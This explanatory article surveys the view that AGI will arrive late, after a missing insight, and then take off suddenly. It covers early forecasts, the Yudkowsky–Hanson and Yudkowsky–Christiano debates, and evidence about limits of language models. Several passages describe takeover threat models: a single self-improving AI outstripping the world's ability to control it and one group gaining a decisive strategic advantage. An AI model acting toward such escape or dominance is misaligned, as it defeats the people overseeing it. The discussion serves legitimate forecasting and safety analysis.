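# Long timelines and sudden takeoff: the view that advanced AI awaits a missing insight

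## What does the view claim?

People who hold this view expect today's artificial intelligence (AI) methods to fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a capable human can, including learning new ones unaided. They think a different and much better method is possible, but that finding it may take years or decades. They expect superintelligence to follow soon after someone finds it. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain.

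Steven Byrnes (2025) studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes a future much like the following and expects it to happen. In one version, set around 2040, descendants of today's chatbots are cheap and as ordinary as mobile phones. They do a huge amount of paid work, but people still have to assign it and step in when a long project drifts. The models improve and data centres grow every year, but the models still need this supervision. Meanwhile, a few researchers publish papers on an odd learning algorithm that wins on a couple of benchmarks and interests almost nobody else. One winter they fix something, and the algorithm begins to learn whatever they give it. By summer it outthinks them in every field they try, and thousands of copies are running on chips that other people bought for other purposes.

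### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text and then refine it with further training. The term has broadened over time, and Byrnes applies it to systems that also handle images, use tools and run inside larger software. This broad sense is the relevant one here, because hardly anyone thinks that a bare text predictor will become AGI. A prediction that "LLMs will not get there" is therefore only interesting if it also covers systems with tools and long reasoning.

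A paradigm is a broad way of building AI, with its own learning algorithm and source of training signal (the feedback from which the system learns). Within a paradigm, progress comes from refinement and scale. How different a method must be to count as a new paradigm is partly a matter of taste. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) presents the history of AI as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design behind current LLMs in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A successor could branch off at any of these points. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both say "new paradigm" but have different sizes of change in mind. LeCun, on Alexander's reading, expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not an LLM, while Marcus expects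 that deep learning will need to be combined with something else.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI. People measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), or in FLOP per second for a rate. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a single chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second more than 600 years. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so whoever has the hardware to train a model can usually run a great many copies of it.

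That gap is one source of a hardware overhang, in which more computing hardware exists than a newly found kind of AI needs. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, as soon as one powerful AI exists, there are probably many. For example, if a data centre holds 100,000 chips and the new AI needs ten of them to run, the owner can start 10,000 copies on the first day, or fewer copies that think faster. An overhang can result from chips accumulating over the years or from an efficient algorithm. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* stresses the algorithm, which uses existing machines far better than earlier methods did.

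A timeline is the time from now until AGI or another stated level of AI. Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest importance to superintelligence. It is sudden if it takes anything from days to about two years, and gradual if it takes longer. For a new paradigm, takeoff begins while that paradigm still looks unimportant, however much work the older kind of AI is doing by then. A common alternative definition starts takeoff at human level, which would leave out the progress up to human level that the boldest part of the view is about.

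### Five separable claims

The view is a chain, and a person can accept some links and reject others.

1. Present methods stop short of AGI. LLMs will not become AGI, however large they grow and whatever tools and further training developers add.
2. A much better method exists, and nobody has discovered it.
3. Finding it will take a long time.
4. It needs far less hardware than will exist by the time somebody finds it.
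5. Little work separates its first impressive result from superintelligence.

Some prominent researchers share the doubt about present methods. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun as saying that scaling LLMs alone will not produce human-level AI. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says the years of scaling have given way to an "age of research again, just with big computers". In these quotes, neither researcher discusses how fast AI would advance after a discovery, so the quotes don't show that either expects a sudden takeoff.

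Together, the first three claims imply that AGI will arrive late, because LLMs can't reach it and the approach that can is hard to find. The last two imply that it will arrive suddenly. A low hardware requirement lets its discoverers run many copies, or very fast ones, and a short path from first result to superintelligence means that each copy soon becomes very clever. If only one of these two claims held, the outcome would be stranger and milder, with either many minds that stay mediocre for years or a single brilliant machine that fills a data centre.

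Defenders of the view see a link between a late arrival and a sudden takeoff. Anders Sandberg argued in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk given with Carl Shulman, that if ideas are the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while everyone waits for the idea. A longer search therefore leaves a larger hardware overhang.

Removing different links from the argument changes the forecast in different directions. If LLMs do reach AGI, then AGI comes early, and a better method could matter only afterwards, as a route from AGI to something stronger. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) lists paradigm shifts as one of four such routes, along with plain scaling, large collectives of AIs, and AI that improves AI. The undiscovered method would then arrive in a world that already had AGI to look for it and deal with it, which is very different from the 2040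 story.

If LLMs fall short and no far better method exists, AGI will either never arrive or arrive through thousands of small, separate improvements. There is no obvious point at which that kind of progress would become sudden.

If the missing insight is found soon, the takeoff would still be largely sudden, but it would not be far off. Alexander makes this point against people who treat the need for a new paradigm as a reason to relax. He argues that the next paradigm could come within a few years and that the data centres to scale it up already exist. Fewer chips would be available, though, if the insight came very early than if it came late.

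If the new method needs a lot of computing power, the first AGI will strain its builder's budget. It will also stay rare because it is expensive, which is how AI Impacts describes the alternative to a hardware overhang. Further growth will have to wait for chip factories. This is the soft takeoff case in Sandberg's argument, where the first AI already uses about as much hardware as its builders can afford.

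The claim that little work would remain after the missing insight is the one most open to challenge from ordinary experience with technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments, warns that even a fundamental conceptual breakthrough might not bring large gains at once. The benefits of some algorithmic improvements appear only at large scale, so small experiments miss them. Engineers also have to fit a new algorithm to existing chips and software. The report concludes that if AI needs a breakthrough, getting past the present limits could take many years. A defender can reply that these difficulties come from methods that need a lot of compute, and that a method that needs little would avoid most of them. The reply may be right, but it depends on the view's other claim about suddenness, that the hardware requirement is low, so the two claims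 are less independent than they look.

The same goes for much of the chain. Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole view about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each the total is 59 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is 17. Few defenders reason that way, because many of them start from the hypothesis that general intelligence rests on a fairly compact learning algorithm, a "simple core". Such a core would make it easier to believe that a better method exists, that it runs on modest hardware, and that little remains to be done once somebody has it. Those three claims would lose most of their support together if there were no such core.

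### Three meanings of "sudden"

Matthew Barnett collected the rival definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) after finding that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different from what Barnett had assumed. Three meanings account for most uses of the terms.

A sudden takeoff is a jump in what AI can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, calling a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months to years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, instead measured how surprising a jump was by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate of progress. The two measures can disagree, since AI can improve a lot in a year by following a trend that was already steep. The forum post *“Slow”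 takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth". It suggests that a smooth takeoff would on average take less calendar time, because AI would be contributing to AI development throughout. Most of the sceptical evidence concerns breaks in the trend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, judges the specific proposals for a large jump unlikely, though it takes seriously the idea that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock new abilities all at once.

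Sudden takeoff can also mean a jump in AI's effect on the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even slow takeoff, by this definition, means growth of about 19 per cent a year. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to measure how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes in each calendar year. A jump in AI's ability might not show up in either measure for a while. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguish the speed of takeoff from the speed at which AI spreads through the economy. They point out that if AI progressed quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly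 outside them, outsiders would see little of what was happening.

The last meaning of "sudden" is local, a jump confined to one group. The classic dispute about it is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to outstrip the rest of the world's ability to control it. Hanson expected many projects to advance quickly but more or less together. In one of his models, the economy doubles on a scale of months, so the world changes suddenly without any one project jumping ahead. The local sense matters most for power because a jump inside one group could give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

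On their own, the five claims lead only to the jump in ability. To get the jump in effects, a defender has to add that superintelligence quickly turns thought into machines, medicines or weapons. To get the local jump, a defender has to add that the discoverers stay ahead of everyone else for as long as takeoff lasts. Cheap hardware lets a small group do the work unaided, but it also lets any other group repeat the work once the method leaks. Byrnes expects all three kinds of suddenness, and many of the arguments against that position count against only one of them.

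### Two neighbouring views

LeCun, for example, expects both a new paradigm and gradual progress. His proposed alternative to LLMs is a system that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it. Sarma and colleagues place this among the targeted innovations that a more moderate group of critics expect to be enough for AGI. These critics share the doubt about LLMs, but Sarma and colleagues describe them as expecting AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, with a gradual takeoff.

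Other forecasters keep the leap and drop the wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff that starts with an "Automated Coder", an AI that automates machine learning engineering, and lasts 18 months at full speed. It takes that figure from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The driver is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier or faster. Eighteen months is sudden by any reasonable standard, so the difference from the late and sudden view lies in the cause. Byrnes explains it with a rough formula from Bostrom:

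$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort applied}}{\text{difficulty of improving the AI}}$$

In the early scenario, progress is hard and getting harder, but large numbers of AI systems doing research increase the effort even faster. In the late scenario, progress is easy once somebody has the right idea, so a small human team is enough and AI self-improvement isn't necessary. The warning sign for the early scenario is AI doing a growing share of AI research, while the late one might give no sign that anyone outside a small field would recognise.

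It is unusual to expect advanced AI to arrive both late and suddenly. Cotra remarks that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait before it starts. In their table of the main positions, Sarma and colleagues pair rapid takeoff with AGI by the early 2030s. They describe the question of takeoff as premature for the most severe critics of deep learning, who expect AGI in the 2050s or later. The table has no row for people who expect a long wait followed by a sudden takeoff.

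The timelines that count as "long" have also become shorter. Cotra recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Current defenders of the late and sudden view often give figures like Byrnes's "probably 5 to 25 years", which from mid-2025 means roughly 2030 to 2050. That is long only compared with the one to four years that some heads of AI companies forecast. The ranges now overlap. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a forum post, still holds that transformers will not lead to AGI and that a better paradigm must replace them. Yet it gives a range of 2 to 10 years, with more weight on the early part, because LLMs will speed up the search for one.

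## Where did the idea come from?

The view that advanced AI will arrive late and suddenly combines two ideas that began separately. Some early writers argued that a machine able to design machines would set off runaway improvement. Others argued that nobody could build such a machine without first discovering something new about thinking.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought its builders would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. His explosion therefore also depended on a discovery, but he expected it soon. Luke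 Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that Good guessed 1978 in 1962, and by 1970 had changed his guess to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Good based his 1962 forecast on the pace of evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but creatures in human form existed for only about a million of them. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The same kind of machine, at many times the expense, would probably match a human baby, and a baby Newton would cost only a few per cent more. If he was right, there is no reason to expect an improving AI to slow down at the human level. His argument assumes that what evolution did quickly is easy for engineers, which nobody has shown.

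The other idea comes from John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. His best-known remark on it exists in several versions. The earliest that Muehlhauser could find is in a 1977 article, which quotes McCarthy as saying that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He listed the requirements as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take "five to 500 years". Four years later his colleague Marvin Minsky quoted the range as four to 400. Hans Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered the requirements as two Newtons and three Einsteins.

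With his range of five to 500 years, McCarthy was declining to forecast rather than predicting a long wait, and he still declined thirty years later. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would come. Many of his colleagues did expect a long wait. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 42 per cent expected adult human-level machines to take more than 50 years.

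McCarthy also believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them", and that an AI might make itself more and more intelligent by thinking about AI. These ideas make up most of the late and sudden view, though he doesn't combine them. According to Moravec's figures, AI researchers in the 1970s had machines that did about a million operations per second, and the cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes that Virginia Tech built in 2004 for about six million dollars did more than ten trillion. If McCarthy was right, that cluster would have been fast enough to run ten million copies of the missing program as soon as somebody wrote it.

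### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec was McCarthy's student at Stanford, worked on computer vision, and thought his adviser was wrong about the hardware. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he used human vision to estimate how far computers fell short. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, the visual part of the brain is deep enough for about a thousand layers of simple processing, and the eye takes in about ten images a second. Matching this would take 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole million-point image. The PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the day, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow, or 100,000 times if a clever program could skip most of the work.

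Moravec's favourite comparison was with flight. It is hard to design an aircraft around a feeble engine, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. He thought researchers would still have to write the programs, but that more powerful hardware would let them try schemes that were too slow on existing machines, and that the results would lead them to better ones.

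McCarthy had read an earlier version. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) say that the AI ideas of the time might fall short of human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. By Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 could do everything the brain does to a single image in 160,000 seconds, and a newer model could do it in 32,000, or about nine hours. McCarthy reasoned that if vision lacked only speed, somebody should be able to leave a program running overnight and show that it worked.

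It's a good objection, but a scientist who waits nine hours for each result will not get through many ideas. The later history of neural networks mostly supports Moravec, since the basic idea dates from the 1950s but became really useful only when computers were fast enough to train large networks. McCarthy conceded at the time that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

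Moravec kept the argument but pushed back the dates. In the mid-1970s he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the 1990s he was predicting that a $1,000 personal computer would match the brain's 100 trillion operations per second by about 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) claimed that AI improves about as fast as the machines available to researchers. Some colleagues said that the hardware was sufficient and only concepts were missing. Moravec replied in *ripples and puddles* that this was plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in so much raw data.

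### Two forecasts built on cheap computers

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, saw theory as the main bottleneck in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), although his best-known forecast, like Moravec's, depends on falling computer prices. He thought AI first needed a general account of problem solving, which might take anywhere from one to 50 years. After that, he expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself within five or ten years, and human-level ability in several fields a few years later.

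Hardware takes over at that point. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with today's human community as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys and $R$ the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff wrote

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Spending buys researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper, which makes the next researchers cheaper. The constant $A$ is set so that the human community alone halves the price every four years. Together the equations give

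$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

The squared term makes $c$ reach infinity at a definite date. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community at the starting price, that date is about 11 years away. Solomonoff knew that an infinity means the equations have broken down, so he estimated only hundredfold growth over those 11 years. He allowed about ten years before that to build enough machines to match the human community. That is gradual by any definition used here, but his prices imply that finding the theory later would shorten the process. Ten thousand brain-sized machines would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and 100 million in 2025, so somebody who found the theory in 2025 could buy the whole artificial community almost at once.

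The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came closer to the modern view. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely from the trend in hardware. But he expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He also thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the people who took it, and imagined them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". He could describe the world a month or two after that step, or even a day or two after, only by analogy.

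Some critics denied that computers would ever become intelligent, however cheap they became. McCarthy lists the philosopher John Searle, who called the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent, and Hubert Dreyfus, who called AI impossible. The physicist Roger Penrose argued from results in logic showing that no algorithm can settle every question in certain areas of mathematics. McCarthy answered that people can't guarantee that they will settle them all either. Vinge considered the possibility that the critics were right. In that case, hardware gets very powerful and then levels off, and nothing ever "wakes up". These objections count against machine intelligence in general, so they don't particularly support McCarthy's milder position that a machine could think but nobody yet knows how to make one.

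### One project or a whole economy?

Yudkowsky and Hanson had their dispute about a local jump on a shared blog in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the posts. ("Foom" is the sound of something going up very fast.)

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection produced ever more complicated animals, but the process of selection hardly changed. Similarly, science produces more and more knowledge, but scientists have the same brains as the first farmers. Progress accelerated anyway, because discoveries lead to other discoveries. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would also be improving the system that makes the discoveries, so Yudkowsky expected a different kind of growth to follow.

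He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away unless each event triggers more than one further event. Slightly above that threshold, the reaction can grow faster than anyone can respond. In the scenario that worried him most, programmers with little or no insight into intelligence build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It crosses the threshold, improves itself to the level of a very clever human, gains the insight its makers lacked, and then completes its improvement very quickly.

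He expected the gains to stay inside one project because AI systems could not easily trade what they had learned. Each research group used its own design, and nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and use it in a new program. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a rival with a different design.

Hanson replied with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had better insights so early, or a clearer plan for using tools to improve tools. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because a good tool also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large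 community of makers and users.

Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the biggest accelerations in growth should coincide with them. But the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry each sped up growth by a similar amount. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote was of little use to farmers. Yudkowsky protested that this read too much into his remarks. Hanson then asked why, if such changes had not caused past speed-ups, anyone should expect one to cause the next. Yudkowsky could reply that no earlier change went as deep as an AI rewriting itself. That is true, but it also means that history can do little to confirm his theory.

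Each of them has since been right about something. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would consist of many narrow specialists, because he thought a machine that could do a biologist's research would need a mind that could learn other jobs too. Language models are general in much that way. But he thought trained knowledge would not transfer between projects, and developers now download finished models and build on them every day. He also ruled out programmers smoothly improving an AI to human level and somewhat beyond without an intelligence explosion on the way. The recent history of language models looks more like that than like the scenarios he favoured.

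For someone who expects a new paradigm, the central question in the debate is whether AI design is "lumpy", Hanson's term for design whose quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Language models have needed many small improvements. A brain-like learning algorithm might need fewer, but Engelbart's case is a reason not to infer that from the brilliance of the central idea.

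### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the argument into a formula that both sides could use and that Byrnes later borrowed. The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If a field puts in ten units of effort a year and each unit of intelligence takes five, the AI gains two units a year. If each unit of intelligence took only a tenth of a unit of effort, the same people would add a hundred units a year.

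The equation is true by definition, because recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by results. Its predictions depend on what one believes about effort and recalcitrance. Good and Yudkowsky mostly give reasons for effort to soar, since the AI joins in the work. Bostrom also gave a reason for recalcitrance to collapse. If programmers are missing one key insight for a long time, then when somebody finally has it, the AI might jump from below the human level to far above it without stopping in between. In this late and sudden view, effort looks wasted for years because more of the usual work doesn't remove the obstacle, and then a small group gets all the results at once.

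Bostrom offered this as a possibility. He did not show that intelligence has a missing piece of that sort, or that the rest of the system would already be in place when that piece was found.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case that such arguments assume too much in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs very strong evidence and has very little. He points out that good ideas get harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. A single step that can't be sped up can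 also limit a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time is eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the program runs only ten times faster. Energy, factories and the laws of physics set further limits.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Programs for chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction have received exponentially more computing power over the years but improved only linearly. The chess and Go results support his argument less than they seem to, because every 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds.

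Thorstad's objections apply most strongly to versions that need a long run of self-improvement, which are Good's explosion, Solomonoff's infinity and Yudkowsky's chain reaction. A single leap after a missing insight does not need one. The best reason to expect fast progress after a discovery is that nobody has yet made the easy improvements, and Thorstad accepts that research often goes quickly at first. He denies that the pace would last through many orders of magnitude. His paper therefore allows for a quick rise to somewhat above human level, but gives reasons to doubt that the same burst would continue to something vastly more intelligent. His demand for evidence also applies to the single leap, as does the point about computing power, because a large stock of idle chips might run many more copies of a mind without producing a much better one.

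### Yudkowsky against Christiano

By 2021 Yudkowsky's main opponent was Paul Christiano, whose essay *Takeoff Speeds* had persuaded many people in AI safety to expect a gradual takeoff. On 14 September Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage, and the two then argued about it. *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) contains both the commentary and the conversation. It is the place to compare the two views directly, because Yudkowsky has to say which steps in Christiano's argument he rejects.

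Christiano argued in his essay that a slightly worse AI would come before any incredibly intelligent one and would already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a predecessor but denied that it need have much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was nearly critical but producing far less power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go. Yudkowsky reckoned that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, yet they have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

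Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build reactors, whereas AI companies work on usefulness directly and so should get it more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought the main fact still held: a modest number of genetic changes to something like a chimpanzee had opened up wide ranges of new abilities at once. Designs with that property therefore exist, he argued, and AI research could run into one.

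Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about the economy. Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth of about 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly ended it, partly because he thought regulation and habit would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much.

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, was an awkward case for both Christiano and Yudkowsky. It could do a wide range of things, like the intermediate systems Christiano expected. Yudkowsky called its generality "weirdly shallow" because he thought it had absorbed a huge number of surface patterns but was still less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He allowed that this was another route to some abilities, and that AI built this way might develop somewhat more smoothly. But he thought the deeper kind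 of generality was still just as real, and just as likely to arrive before the shallow kind had remade the economy.

### What language models changed

Over the next few years the shallow kind got much better, and many people who had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky and Bostrom stopped expecting a sudden leap by an obscure project. They changed their minds partly because general ability had appeared early, in systems that were plainly worse than people at many things, and had grown with each larger model. The money and hardware involved were also enormous, so there was little sign of a brain-sized program that would run on an ordinary computer. Several companies stayed close together by using similar methods. The public could also use the intermediate systems, which hardly existed in the old story.

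All of this evidence is about language models, so it counts against the old picture only to the extent that AGI will be a language model or will be built in much the same way. Steven Byrnes, the clearest example of someone who still holds the old picture, thinks it won't. In his view, the last few years show what imitating human text can do, but the learning algorithm that makes people intelligent is still missing, as McCarthy's breakthroughs were in 1977. Yudkowsky's distinction between shallow and deep generality is compatible with this view. But Byrnes has dropped the part of the story that Good began with, because he thinks an AI could become superintelligent without redesigning itself.

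## Will present methods stop short of general intelligence?

If a large language model can become AGI, no missing insight is required. The late and sudden view therefore depends on LLMs having a ceiling, a level of ability that more computing power, tools and training will not take them past. People often argue for a ceiling by saying that progress has slowed, but either claim can be true without the other.

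The pace of progress alone does not show whether a method has a limit. On an ordinary S-shaped curve, growth is fastest halfway to the limit, so a method could have a record year when half of its possible gains have already been made. Progress can also slow when there is no limit. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of ability, progress slows once computing budgets stop growing exponentially, but it never has to stop.

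The claim that progress is slowing is the easier one to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the historical pace and about six and a half times at the 2025 pace.

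Many people nevertheless became sceptical of short timelines during 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how this scepticism followed excitement over the first reasoning models and gave way in early 2026, when many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Some of the disappointment came from high expectations. Greenblatt had thought there were decent arguments for eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, and the models fell short of that even though they were improving faster than before. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a forecast of time horizons made in mid-January 2026 already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

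Progress has not slowed, at least on software. To argue that present methods will stop short of general intelligence, a sceptic has to say what LLMs lack and why developing those methods further won't supply it.

### Why there might be a ceiling

LLMs get most of their knowledge from imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce human output. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the real continuation of each text more likely. This rewards agreement with the text, whether or not the text is right. If a perfect predictor of everything people wrote before 1900 were asked about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit, it would give the guesses of nineteenth-century astronomers, and general relativity, which explains the drift, would count as a prediction error.

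That is a good reason to expect imitation to level off near existing human knowledge, though it could go somewhat further. If five people each answer a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. A model that has learned the majority's answer does better than any of the five. It also draws on more fields than one person could study, and a known result in one field can sometimes solve a problem in another. But the training does not favour a new idea over an old one when the new idea is true and the old one is false.

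Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks favours true ideas. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. A model can therefore learn things that nobody wrote down, but it has to reach a correct answer by luck or existing skill before there is anything to reinforce. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including a success, but if the rate is one in a billion, they will almost certainly include none and the model will learn nothing.

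The method also needs a way to check results. A computer can test whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but not whether a question is worth five years of someone's career. Developers can have another model do the grading, but then training favours whatever that model scores highly. Sceptics claim that skill acquired on checkable tasks mostly doesn't transfer to other tasks.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) cites what AI companies buy as evidence for this. A supply chain of firms creates environments in which models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. The essay argues that this training would be pointless if a system that learned like a person were close, because the system would soon pick up such skills on the job. But the spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company with customers this year would pay for the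 training even if it expected a better learner in three years.

Another argument is that present models don't retain what they learn on the job. Once training ends, developers freeze the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model can still learn from its context, the text it has in view, so it can pick up an unfamiliar notation during an afternoon's work. It loses this knowledge afterwards unless somebody saves notes. A mathematician who spends three years on a problem acquires concepts that make the old difficulties look easy, whereas a frozen model that returns to the problem just has more notes to read. Continual learning, or lasting learning from new experience during use, would remove this difference. Developers approximate it with longer contexts, better notes and frequent retraining. Byrnes thinks nobody can turn the later stages of LLM training into real continual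 learning.

Sceptics also point to the quantity of data. A child who hears 30,000 words a day has heard about 200 million by the age of 18. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is tens of thousands of times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since children also see and touch things, and the models learn many more subjects and languages than a child does. People who believe that a much more efficient method remains undiscovered rely heavily on this gap as evidence. Where data is plentiful, needing a lot of it only makes training more expensive, so the gap suggests a ceiling on present methods mainly where data is scarce, as in a new field with only a few papers.

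### A forecast that can be marked

In March 2025, the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case*, a forecast that makes most of these arguments specific enough to check. Ruthenis (2025) expected none of the known ways of improving LLMs to reach AGI. He thought somebody would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would be dead within a year of that. His rough guess was 5 to 15 years.

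Ruthenis pictured an LLM's abilities as separate points, each a problem whose solution appears in the training data, together with its closest neighbours. On this view, a model may do one task superbly and fail at another that anyone capable of the first could also do. He thought people missed this because they had a poor idea of what the training data contained and because they did part of the work themselves. For example, a scientist might ask a model for ten hypotheses, pick the good one, and credit the model with the discovery, even though the scientist supplied the judgement.

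Ruthenis applied the same picture to long projects. As a project goes on, the situation drifts further from anything in the training data, but the agent still has to stay on course. He thought LLMs were about as bad at this as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and that larger stocks of memorised templates only hid the problem for longer.

The one exception he allowed was if AI solved mathematics, which he didn't expect. In that case he could not say what would follow, and his other predictions might fail.

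### The mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis did expect AI to do well on FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, because he thought the benchmark was "not that difficult". Epoch added its hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

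Over the same summer, AI began to settle famous questions that, unlike benchmark problems, had no known answers. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic LLM, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain algebraic maps can be undone. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a mathematician friend had suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians verified the result.

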